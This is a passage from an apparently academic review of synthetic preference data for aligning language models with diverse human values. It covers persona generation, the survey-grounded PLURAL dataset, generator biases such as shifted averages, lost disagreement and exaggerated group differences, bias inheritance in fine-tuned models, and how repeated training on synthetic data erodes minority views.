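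No step uses data on anyone's opinions. Two personas with the same age, sex, education and job may differ in their values, but only because of randomly drawn personality scores and how the language model interprets them. Since demographics explain so little of how people answer questions about values, most of a persona's values have to be guessed. The guesses can be poor even on matters of fact. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) had two language models answer for the Korean personas, and their answers differed from the results of a national survey on media and AI use by 14 to 19 percentage points on average.

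The attributes also involve assumptions. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the million Korean personas with official figures. Age, sex and province matched closely. But according to the dataset's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently, and this assumption makes some combinations of attributes unrealistic. Among the personas, women's share of male-dominated occupations is two to three times the official figure. In a survey of Korean graduates, those who had studied engineering were about 15 percentage points more likely to work as plant and machine operators than those who had studied humanities, but among the personas the difference is 1 point. Song and Hong add that the documentation does not identify which statistical tables the designers used or what dates they refer to,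 so a developer can't easily tell which population the personas are meant to match.

Starting from individual records would keep more of these combinations. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did this with anonymised US census records and then produced preference pairs. But census records don't cover people's values, so the researchers drew each persona's core values from a list they had written and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. A filter like this can remove people who are merely unusual, a risk that Greco and colleagues also point out.

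To make a preference pair, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a question from PRISM without seeing any persona, then rewrite the answer to suit one. The rewrite became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. They made 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total. No person chose between the two answers. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite, and GPT-4, playing the persona, agreed 96% of the time.

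They also asked 80 people to play 20 of the personas. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and the participants' was substantial, mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that GPT-4 plays a persona much as people do. But the participants were also guessing from a description, so the test can't show whether someone who fits the description would have chosen the same way.

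No available dataset records everything about a person. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that existing large datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole, realistic people. A census, for example, records occupations but not opinions, so a model has to supply the opinions.

### Real survey answers

Surveys of values record opinions along with some facts about the respondents, so a developer can train on the answers directly instead of generating synthetic ones. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) treats each question in the World Values Survey as a classification task, in which the model learns to predict an answer from a fixed list of options. But people ask chatbots open-ended questions, such as whether to move back in with their mother, and a model that predicts survey answers well may not give advice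 that reflects the same values.

In survey-grounded generation, a language model turns people's survey answers into realistic conversations. Agarwal and colleagues' PLURAL dataset is a large example. Some earlier work took only the questions from a values survey and had a model generate the answers, so the answers were again guesses.

PLURAL starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Between 2017 and 2022, trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, mostly face to face. The national samples are designed to be representative and usually have at least 1,200 people.

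The researchers first sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the groups about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. The psychologist Milton Rokeach called such beliefs prescriptive. The researchers excluded questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and questions about personal practices, such as attending religious services. Two of them labelled every group separately and agreed on about 80%. They kept all 35 groups that at least one of them had labelled prescriptive, then added six after discussion, for a total of 41.

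The filter makes sense for a dataset meant to guide advice, but it disadvantages religious groups. The profiles in the published examples give the respondent's country, sex, age band, education and size of city, but not their religion. If the other profiles are the same, the generator has to infer a respondent's faith from their views on other matters.

Next, the researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They divided each country's respondents by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which makes 24 cells, and used the survey's own weights to decide how many people each cell should supply. To see whether 100 was enough, they simulated 10,000 draws per country and measured each draw's total variation distance from the country's weighted distribution. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells' shares:

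$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

Here $p_c$ is cell $c$'s share of the sample and $q_c$ is its share of the country. A distance of 0.05 means that 5 people in 100 would have to change cells for the sample to match the country. With 100 respondents, at least 99% of draws in every country had a distance below 0.05.

This fixes the mix of ages, sexes and education levels, but 100 people is a small sample for estimating opinions. The margin of error for the share who hold a given view is up to about 10 points. A random sample of that size also has about a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the country, and stratifying by age, sex and education does little to raise the chance of including a small religious or ethnic minority. So although PLURAL adds countries that other datasets miss, it may leave out the smaller groups within them.

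### From one answer to a preference pair

For each respondent and question group, a generator then receives the respondent's profile, the questions and the answers, and writes five preference pairs about different situations. Each pair must use a specific, realistic scenario written in the first person. One response must argue for the respondent's position and the other against it, and neither may be neutral. These first responses tend to be terse, so a second request expands each one into a full answer that keeps the same position. The program picks the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no single model's habits dominate. All the pairs are in English.

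One published example comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, who lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Survey answer | Apparently that she would not join an unofficial strike (the published example omits the answer itself) |
| Prompt | Coworkers at a factory plan an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The user fears losing their job and asks what to do. |
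| Preferred response | Don't join. An unofficial strike offers little legal protection, so report the dangers to management or a regulator. |
| Rejected response | Consider joining. The next accident is only a matter of time, and management can't dismiss everyone. |

The position taken in the preferred response presumably comes from the woman's answer, but the generator supplied the factory, the accidents and all the arguments. She might oppose unofficial strikes in general but make an exception for a dangerous workplace. She might also oppose them because she thinks people should obey the law, whereas the preferred response is mostly about the risk of being fired. The second request includes only the question and the position to defend, not her profile or answer, so most of the final text reflects the arguments the generator tends to produce when asked to make a convincing case.

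The instruction to take sides also removes information about how strongly people feel, which many surveys measure on a scale. Someone who slightly favours a position and someone who holds it passionately both end up with a one-sided pair. But the two responses do disagree about values, which solves the problem Zhang and colleagues found with responses drawn from ordinary models.

Five pairs for each of 41 question groups and 100 respondents would make 20,500 pairs per country, or 410,000 in all. Agarwal and colleagues report a total of roughly 500,000. Their training sets had 17,400 to 18,884 pairs per country after some filtering, which fits the lower figure better.

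The dataset is not filtered for views its creators might find objectionable. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains pairs that defend those positions. A developer who uses the data has to decide whether to keep those pairs.

### Does the conversion preserve people's values?

The researchers read 50 pairs from five countries and judged that 98% matched the direction of the respondent's answers. The scenarios' settings were less reliable, and one Japanese scenario involved a cannabis shop, although cannabis is illegal in Japan. The researchers also checked whether similar respondents kept receiving the same scenario, and found high similarity in only 3.3% of the comparisons between those respondents' prompts.

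In a larger test, the researchers checked whether the synthetic data preserved differences between countries, using 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier identified the right country from respondents' original survey answers 89.4% of the time, where chance is 20%. For the synthetic data, the researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred one's, and averaged the differences over each respondent's pairs. From these averages, the classifier identified the right country 78.0% of the time.

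The synthetic data clearly contains information about countries, though somewhat less than the survey does. It is harder to tell where that information comes from, because the generator knew each respondent's country. Subtracting one response from the other removes local details that both share, but not a stereotype that appears only in the preferred response. A better test would be to give the generator an Indian profile with a Brazilian's answers and see which country the classifier picks.

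The synthetic data also seems to preserve differences within countries. After rescaling, the distances between pairs of respondents from the same country had nearly the same distribution as in the survey. This suggests that the generators did not give all Indian respondents, for example, the same views, but it doesn't establish that the same respondents disagree in both datasets.

### Tests of the trained models

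To find out whether a model can learn these values, the researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They compared the results with GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society on nine dimensions, such as how much it rewards individual performance. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, for example whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally, and GPT-5 Mini placed every answer on a scale from 1 to 7. With $\hat\mu_d$ for the model's average on dimension $d$ and $\mu^*_d$ for the country's GLOBE score, the error is

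$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{d=1}^{9} |\hat\mu_d - \mu^*_d|$$

Training on PLURAL reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Training on Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected from real raters, helped moderately in India but not in Brazil, even though it supplied more pairs for both countries. PLURAL also reduced the error for Brazil with two Qwen models, but by a smaller 6% to 7%.

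GLOBE is a useful check because different researchers designed it and surveyed different people. But it surveyed middle managers, who aren't typical of a country, and its scores come from a 2004 book, so some of the remaining error may come from GLOBE itself. The models also remain well short of the target. For India, the average error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, and the models for different countries are much more alike than the countries are.

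Human evaluations partly supported these results. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 people recruited through Prolific compared answers from the PLURAL model and the original model without knowing which was which, and picked the one more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the difference from chance was not statistically significant. Against the model trained on Community Alignment, the overall probability was 0.57, which was also not significantly different from chance.

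The figure of 0.66 probably overstates the difference a user would notice, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts, out of 900, on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This makes differences easier to see without favouring either model, but on most prompts the answers would be more alike and the preference presumably closer to 0.5. The evaluators were also unrepresentative. Across both comparisons, 52 of the 68 Indian evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men. The groups that most need synthetic data are often the hardest to recruit to check it, and Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there.

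### Survey answers compared with invented personas

For India, Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the survey answers were necessary. They searched PersonaHub for personas containing the string "india" and found about 1,300. They used the same generators and the same two steps to turn these personas into preference pairs. They then trained one model on about 5,000 of these pairs and another on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from PLURAL's Indian data.

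| Training data | Pairs | Error against GLOBE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub | about 5,000 | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, random sample for India | 5,000 | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| PLURAL, all of India | 18,096 | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The 18.1% reduction in error is smaller than the 27.7% in the main test because the model trained on just over a quarter as many pairs. The 18.1% figure is the right one to compare with PersonaHub because the amounts of data are about equal. Grounding the data in the survey reduced the error about two and a half times as much as using invented personas did.

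The comparison supports survey grounding, but it doesn't show that the recorded answers caused the improvement. PLURAL's pairs also come from questions about values, put to a sample that matches India's adults, and PersonaHub has neither advantage. The string "india" also appears in "Indiana" and "American Indian", so PersonaHub's Indian personas may be a poor set unless the researchers removed such cases. A stricter test would give the generator PLURAL's questions and profiles but make it guess the answers. If that did nearly as well, the real answers would be adding little. The comparison also covered only one country.

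### What the data inherits from the survey

Survey-grounded data is existing human data in another form. No new people are consulted, so it can't represent a population better than the survey did, except by accident.

PLURAL uses the survey's weights to choose its respondents, and those weights assume that people who agreed to an interview resemble others in the same cell. Where that assumption fails, the error carries over into the synthetic data. To limit such errors, the Korean media survey described by Kim and Cho starts from each person's chance of selection, adjusts for household members who didn't respond, and then rakes the weights to population totals. Kim and Cho still caution that its estimates contain errors from sampling, memory and the wording of questions.

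Generation can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each respondent yields about 205 pairs, so the roughly 20,000 pairs for India represent the views of only 100 people. Generating 2,000 pairs per respondent would add no information about India. Adding respondents would help, and the survey has over a thousand in nearly every country, though processing them all would cost more.

PLURAL includes the same number of people from every country, which suits its purpose of training one model per country. Pooling the data to train a single model gives Iceland as much influence as India. Weighting the countries by population would mean giving each Indian respondent several thousand times the weight of each Icelandic one.

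The survey interviews also took place between 2017 and 2022, so a developer who trains on PLURAL at the end of 2026 is using answers that are four to nine years old. A newer generator may write more convincing scenarios, but updating the opinions in them would require new interviews.

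## Biases that synthetic data takes from the model that wrote it

When a model guesses the opinions of a group missing from the corpus, it can get the group's average opinion wrong. It can also make members agree with each other far more than real people do, or tie opinions too closely to attributes, so that nearly every invented churchgoer is conservative. A dataset can have one of these errors without the others, and checking averages detects only the first.

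Most of the evidence comes from asking language models to answer survey questions as personas, because researchers can compare the results with real people's answers. Fewer experiments have tested whether a model trained on the data reproduces the errors.

### Shifted averages

The more of a persona a model invents, the further the average persona can drift from reality. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* describes a test with about a million personas. The researchers drew 1,000 people from census data for each US state, then had six open-weight models add different amounts of detail.

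| Persona | What the model added to the census attributes |
|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing |
| Objective | Facts such as income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists |
| Subjective | The same, plus political affiliation, leisure preferences and so on in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person |

Models then played these personas and voted in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the census-only version came closest to the real 2024 result. The vote moved towards the Democrats as the model added more to the personas, and with free-form descriptions the Democrats won every state. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, whose results were presumably in the training data. It persisted when one model played personas that another had written, so it comes at least partly from the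 personas. Asking the models to be neutral made little difference.

The free-form descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship, which may explain some of the drift. For the subjective personas, a simpler cause is also possible, since a model that makes too many of them Democrats will then predict too many Democratic votes. The direction of the drift depends on the model. Yi-34B, for example, leaned clearly to the right.

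Using a real person's attributes avoids inventing them, but it may not help much either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as American respondents, for over 70,000 combinations of person and question. The models answered once with up to eight facts about the person, such as age, religion and income, and once with none. Llama-2-13B matched the person's real answer 37.0% of the time without these facts and 36.6% with them. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.1% of the time without them and 39.8% with them. Random guessing would match it 27.3% of the time.

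According to the paper's abstract, personas significantly worsened the match in many cases, with disproportionate distortions for under-represented groups. In the detailed results, however, the overall differences were not statistically significant, and the largest changes tended to occur in small groups but went in both directions. With personas, Llama's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job, but rose from 32.9% to 36.2% for the 45 people with the least education. Swings like these are expected in small samples. A gap also remained between larger groups when personas were used, with Qwen matching 40.7% of white respondents' answers and 36.8% of Black respondents'.

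Kim and Cho compared Korean personas with a 2024 national survey of about 8,700 people and found that averages shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated answers for about 8,000 personas, and EXAONE, a model developed in Korea, did so for a similar number. In the survey, 14% of people had used generative AI, compared with 40% in the Gemini panel and 37% in the EXAONE panel. Among people who stream video, the share who watched short videos was 70% in the survey, 30% in the Gemini panel and 57% in the EXAONE panel.

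In this case, more detail helped. When the prompt contained only a persona's age and sex, the average error across age and sex groups was about 22 points for both models. With the full persona, it fell to 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. But the full persona added education, occupation and province as well as an invented life story, so the life story may not have caused the improvement.

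Some of the error came from the wording and order of the questions. The survey described short videos as an "OTT service", a term that Koreans associate with subscription streaming such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok in a separate test, Gemini's figure rose from 32% to 77%. Putting the questions in random order, with the original wording, raised it from 33% to 60%. A developer could easily mistake these effects of the prompt for real characteristics of the group.

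Using several generators, a common remedy, helps only if their errors differ. On a 1-to-5 scale of attitudes to new technology, the Korean survey averaged 2.83, Gemini's panel 2.54 and EXAONE's 3.03. An equal mix of the two panels would average 2.79, close to the survey's result. But both panels overstated the use of generative AI, so the mix would still overstate it by about 25 points. PLURAL's random choice among three generators can likewise dilute the biases of any one generator, but it can't remove a bias that all three share.

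*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tests this remedy on a different bias, the tendency of models to prefer their own summaries when they act as judges. Fine-tuning on data from several generators reduced the bias only marginally more than fine-tuning on data from one, and human data reduced it most.

### Calibrating averages to real answers

Kim and Cho also used some of the real answers to correct the panels, which is known as calibration. They divided the population into 14 groups by sex and age and drew 30% of the survey's respondents at random. For each question, they compared the panel with these people to estimate its error in every group, then fitted a curve to the errors. With $q_c$ for the panel's rate in group $c$ and $a_c$ for the group's age band, the corrected rate was usually

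$$\hat q_c = q_c - (b_0 + b_1 a_c + b_2 a_c^2)$$

They tested the corrected rates on the other 70% of respondents and repeated the process with smaller calibration samples. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Estimate | No real respondents | About 80 | About 860 | 2,598 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini panel, calibrated | 18.3 (uncorrected) | 9.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| EXAONE panel, calibrated | 15.1 (uncorrected) | 8.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
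| Real respondents only, average of each group | – | 13.4 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Real respondents only, regression on age and sex | – | 10.1 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

Calibrating the synthetic panel with answers from 2,598 respondents removed over 70% of its error, but those answers were more accurate on their own. The panel was useful only when real respondents were scarce. A better method for small samples, which pulls each group's average towards the regression's prediction, became more accurate than the calibrated panels somewhere between 250 and 860 respondents.

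Synthetic augmentation matters most for groups with no respondents. Kim and Cho simulated this situation by hiding one group at a time and calibrating on the others. The calibrated Gemini and EXAONE estimates of the hidden group's rates were off by 6.2 and 5.7 points, compared with 8.6 for a regression on the remaining real answers. Teenagers distorted this comparison, because every teenage persona was 19 while the survey's teenagers were 10 to 19. With teenagers excluded, EXAONE still did better than the regression (4.8 points against 6.1), but Gemini did slightly worse (6.7 against 6.2).

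The correction also went out of date quickly. When Kim and Cho applied the 2024 correction to panels for 2025, errors of 12.0 and 13.1 points remained. Reusing the 2024 survey results would have given an error of 6.7 points. Media habits change fast, so a correction for values might last longer.

### Lost disagreement

Synthetic data can match a population's average answer exactly and still be seriously wrong. Suppose 100 people rate the statement "Adult children should put their parents' wishes before their own careers", and a generator rates it on behalf of 100 synthetic people.

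| Answer | Real people | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 30 | 0 |
| *Average* | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| *Standard deviation* | 1.61 | 0.55 |

Suppose sixty people in a real group hold a strong view, but none of the synthetic people meant to represent that group do. If the group is a religious minority with a traditional wing and a liberal one, the synthetic data represents neither wing.

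To measure this loss, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. They call it the collision probability. With $p_a$ for the share of people who give answer $a$,

$$C = \sum_a p_a^2$$

In the example, $C$ is 0.24 for the real people and 0.535 for the synthetic ones. The second value is 2.2 times the first, so the synthetic answers have less than half the effective variety.

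Taday Morocho and colleagues scored a model by how often it matched individuals, but a model can score higher on this measure by showing less disagreement than real people do. A generator that answered 1 for everybody would match 30 of the 100 real people, while one that drew its answers at random in exactly the right proportions would match only 24 on average.

Real models can lose about as much variety as in the example. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models with three surveys, including the World Values Survey, and found median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 for three of them. In the Korean panels, the standard deviation of the attitude scores was 71% of the survey's with Gemini and 85% with EXAONE. On programming problems, however, Skobelev and colleagues found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions varied more than people's.

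One remedy is to ask the model for the distribution of a group's answers instead of having it play one person at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that this generally predicts answers to political questions better. But it can exaggerate the differences within a group, as it did for white Americans in particular. A separate distribution for each question also doesn't show how one person's answers to different questions are related, which a developer would need to know to write consistent preference pairs for that person.

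Giving the model a person's real survey answers restores some of the variety. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares two ways of simulating people's attitudes to money and retirement. Given only demographics, the model chose the most common answer too often and made people in the same demographic group too similar. Adding survey answers made the simulated people more varied, though the size of the improvement depended on the attitude. On a question about whether people check that they can afford a purchase, the model still gave too few "somewhat disagree" answers relative to "completely disagree".

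Fine-tuning on real answers to the questions worked best. It brought the median ratio close to 1 for all four of Skobelev and colleagues' models on all three surveys. The researchers also prove that a model close enough to the real distribution can't lose much disagreement. With $p$ for the real distribution and $q$ for the model's,

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Getting that close takes many real answers from the population, and a missing group has few. The guarantee applies to the generator, but a model later trained on its output may still lose variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that preference training can narrow a model's responses in ways that more data does not fix.

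### Exaggerated differences between groups

A generator can get both the average and the total amount of disagreement right and still stereotype people. The variation in a population's answers is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid g]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid g)\big]$$

The first part is the variation between the averages of the groups $g$, and the second is the disagreement within them. If the total stays the same, exaggerating the differences between groups reduces the disagreement within them.

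Models can greatly exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their politics. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained up to about 67% of the variation in models' answers about confidence in banks, compared with 1.5% among real Americans. If two political camps of equal size split 50–50 overall on a yes-or-no question, 1.5% would mean that 56% of one camp and 44% of the other say yes, while 67% would mean that 91% and 9% do.

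Chen and colleagues tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall distributions reasonably well, but they exaggerated the role of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group. The gaps between groups were two to four times too large. The larger models were no better, and often worse. A campaign that relied on the models to choose a target group would have chosen the wrong one in at least half the cases.

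A simple lookup table predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey 11 to 22 points more accurately than the models did. For each person, the table gave the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. If a developer has enough real data to build such a table, asking a model to guess from the same demographics would make the data worse.

In the Korean study, Gemini exaggerated the effect of age, underestimating video streaming use among people in their sixties by 64 points. Before calibration, both panels were less accurate across age and sex groups than assuming every group had the same rate, which gave an average error of 11.6 points. Kim and Cho also measured how strongly each pair of eight attitudes went together, such as enjoying new technology and finding it easy to use. The pattern of these links among Gemini's personas had a correlation of 0.01 with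 the pattern in the survey, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.35 for EXAONE.

Calibrating by age corrects the gaps between age groups, but not the correlations between attitudes. Survey grounding is the better remedy for these, because each set of answers in a dataset like PLURAL comes from one real person and so preserves the real correlations. The generator can still add stereotypes to the arguments it writes around those answers.

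### From the synthetic data to the trained model

These errors matter for alignment only if training passes them on. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "bias inheritance" for the passing of a generator's biases to a model trained on its output. In their main experiment on gender, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to identify people's professions from 3,600 short biographies. Llama itself had written 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the biographies, and the rest were real and evenly split between men and women.

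The prompts for the synthetic biographies varied in how they brought in gender:

- Neutral prompts asked for a biography of, say, a professor.
- Contextual prompts named a gender, or gave the person a name such as María.
- Contrastive prompts described two colleagues, such as a man and a woman, and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

The trained model got better at classifying men's biographies and worse at classifying women's, regardless of the prompt or the share of synthetic data. Contrastive prompts did more damage than contextual ones. When Li and colleagues asked the trained models to recommend salaries, the figures rose for both sexes, but usually more for men.

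Most of these prompts mention gender, age or culture, and the contrastive ones come close to requesting a biased choice. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary synthetic data, although the contextual prompts resemble those developers use for personas. The neutral prompt best represents ordinary generation, and it produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in response to that prompt in five of the six professions, so a shortage of women in the synthetic text can't explain the disparities.

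Repeating the process with the neutral prompt and a 50% synthetic share widened the salary gap and eventually reduced accuracy for men as well as women.

A developer can't assume that a generator will favour whichever group dominates its pretraining text. In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. Its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and it recommended fewer men for jobs. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training had made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also moved in women's favour, while four Qwen models moved in men's.

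The experiments on culture bear more directly on representing values. Li and colleagues had Llama answer questions from international opinion surveys in roles such as "a person influenced by Arabic culture", then mixed its answers with real ones. Llama's answers were further from real people's for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Spanish and Portuguese. Training on the mixed data made models worse at detecting content such as misogyny and insults, even when the synthetic share was small. But models got better at detecting spam and hate speech when the share was 10% or 20%, so a general test of performance could miss the harm. The proportion of negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic names rose at synthetic shares of 20% and 50%, while it fell for characters with Spanish names.

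All this training was supervised fine-tuning on a model's own output. Li and colleagues did not test DPO, or data from a different generator.

### Values passed on through neutral text

Removing opinionated text from synthetic data may not remove the bias, because a trait can spread through text that seems unrelated to it. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and strictly filtered the sequences. A second model trained on the filtered numbers still picked up the preference.

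An experiment with PRISM found no reliable sign that raters' opinions reach a model through everyday conversations, as they might if values spread this easily. The researchers used only conversations without a set topic, leaving out those about values or controversies. They took about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries, the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, and used DPO to train a separate version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs. They then compared each version's answers to international survey questions with those of people in all four countries.

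The table shows how much closer each version was to its own raters' country than to the other three, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters' country | Advantage for own country |
|---|---|
| US | +0.022 |
| UK | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four versions were closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that pretraining mattered more than the raters. The American and British versions differed slightly in style, such as in how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier told their writing apart only 53% of the time, where chance is about 50%.

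The experiment used such a small model and so few pairs that it could have missed a modest effect. It also tested human raters rather than a generator. Still, it gives developers more reason to worry about opinions a generator states openly than about opinions hidden in neutral text.

### Changing how the model trains

If biased synthetic data is already in the training set, a developer can try to limit its influence. Li and colleagues tested three methods. They put a warning that the text might contain bias in front of each synthetic example, replaced words that reveal gender or culture, or added a penalty to the training loss:

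$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\phi(x,y)]\Big)^2$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's internal numerical representation of a question and its answer. The penalty pushes the model to represent real and synthetic text similarly on average. Because it compares only averages, it can be small even when the synthetic text contains less disagreement than the real text.

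No method worked on every task. The warning was generally best for classifying biographies, while the penalty was generally best for recommending salaries and candidates. Replacing words was weaker for both. With a synthetic share of 50%, the penalty still left some results slightly worse than training without synthetic data. None of the methods worked well when Llama had answered value questions as a member of a given culture, which is the task most like survey personas.

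A different approach uses a small set of trusted labels to correct for errors in a large set of synthetic ones. *DeDPO* (2026) applies this to DPO for image generators. The researchers started with 1,200 high-quality preference pairs and added growing numbers of pairs labelled by another model. Ordinary DPO barely improved, and it got noticeably worse with the largest number of added pairs. The corrected version did better at every size and with all three sources of synthetic labels tested. It is unknown whether this would work for values in a language model. A developer would still need some trusted judgements from the missing group to measure the generator's errors.

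## When repeated training on synthetic data removes minority views

A generator's biases can grow if a model trained on its output generates the next round of training data. This can lead to model collapse, in which models lose diversity, starting with rare cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up from round to round: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit.

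Training on synthetic data forms a loop only when the trained model's output reaches the next generator, directly or through text on the web. A developer who turns survey answers into preference pairs and trains on them once takes on the generator's errors only once, and still has the original survey. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes experiments on image generators in which rare kinds of image disappeared after five to ten rounds without any real data. It contrasts these with more practical conditions for language models, where at most half the data is synthetic and training runs for one to three rounds.

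### How a rare view disappears

Suppose 2% of people hold a view, and a model reproduces everyone's answers in exactly the right proportions. A developer draws 100 answers from the model, trains the next model to match them, and repeats. The chance that none of the first 100 answers expresses the view is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

If that happens, the next model gives the view a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. The risk builds up quickly:

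| Rounds | Chance that the view has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 70% |

This sampling doesn't favour the majority. In some rounds the view's share rises by luck, and its average over many such loops stays at 2%. But a loop can't leave zero once it gets there. If it runs long enough, everyone ends up agreeing, with a 98% chance that the view has vanished and a 2% chance that it has taken over. If $p_t$ is the view's share after round $t$ and $n$ is the number of answers drawn, the expected disagreement shrinks by the same fraction each time:

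$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1}) \mid p_t\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\, p_t(1-p_t)$$

Increasing the sample to 1,000 answers per round cuts the chance of losing the 2% view within ten rounds from 70% to about 3%. A view held by 0.2% of people would then be about as likely to disappear as the 2% view was with the smaller sample.

Real generators also tend to overproduce common answers, and no increase in sample size corrects this. If each round cut a rare view's share by a quarter, a view that started at 2% would fall to about 0.1% after ten rounds.

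### Replacing human data or adding to it

Theorists usually study these loops with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, whose variance represents diversity. In each round they draw $n$ points, estimate the mean and variance, and use the fitted distribution to draw the next round's points. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) summarize what earlier work proved about two versions of this loop.

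If each batch replaces the one before, the variance goes to zero. The estimated variance is right on average in each round, but the errors multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original, so the typical variance shrinks by a fraction of about $1/n$ per round, where $n$ is the number of points in each batch. With one dimension and 100 points per round, about 36% of the variance typically remains after 100 rounds and about 5% after 300. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process as a random walk, in which sampling error moves the estimates in every round and nothing pulls them back.

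If the developer instead keeps the human data and adds each synthetic batch to everything collected so far, the variance levels off. With $\Sigma_t$ for the estimated covariance after round $t$ (in one dimension, just the variance),

$$\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t \mid \Sigma_{t-1}] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n t^2}\Big)\Sigma_{t-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t] \to \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}\,\Sigma_0$$

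The batch added in round $t$ makes up only about $1/t$ of the data, so the expected loss of variance shrinks as $1/t^2$, and the losses have a finite sum. With 100 points per round, the expected variance never falls below 98.4% of its starting value.

### Choosing synthetic data by a skewed standard

Developers usually filter a generator's output, often by comparing it with trusted human data, and many researchers recommend such filtering as a defence against collapse. But Qiao and colleagues prove that a filter can bring collapse back even if the developer never discards any earlier data.

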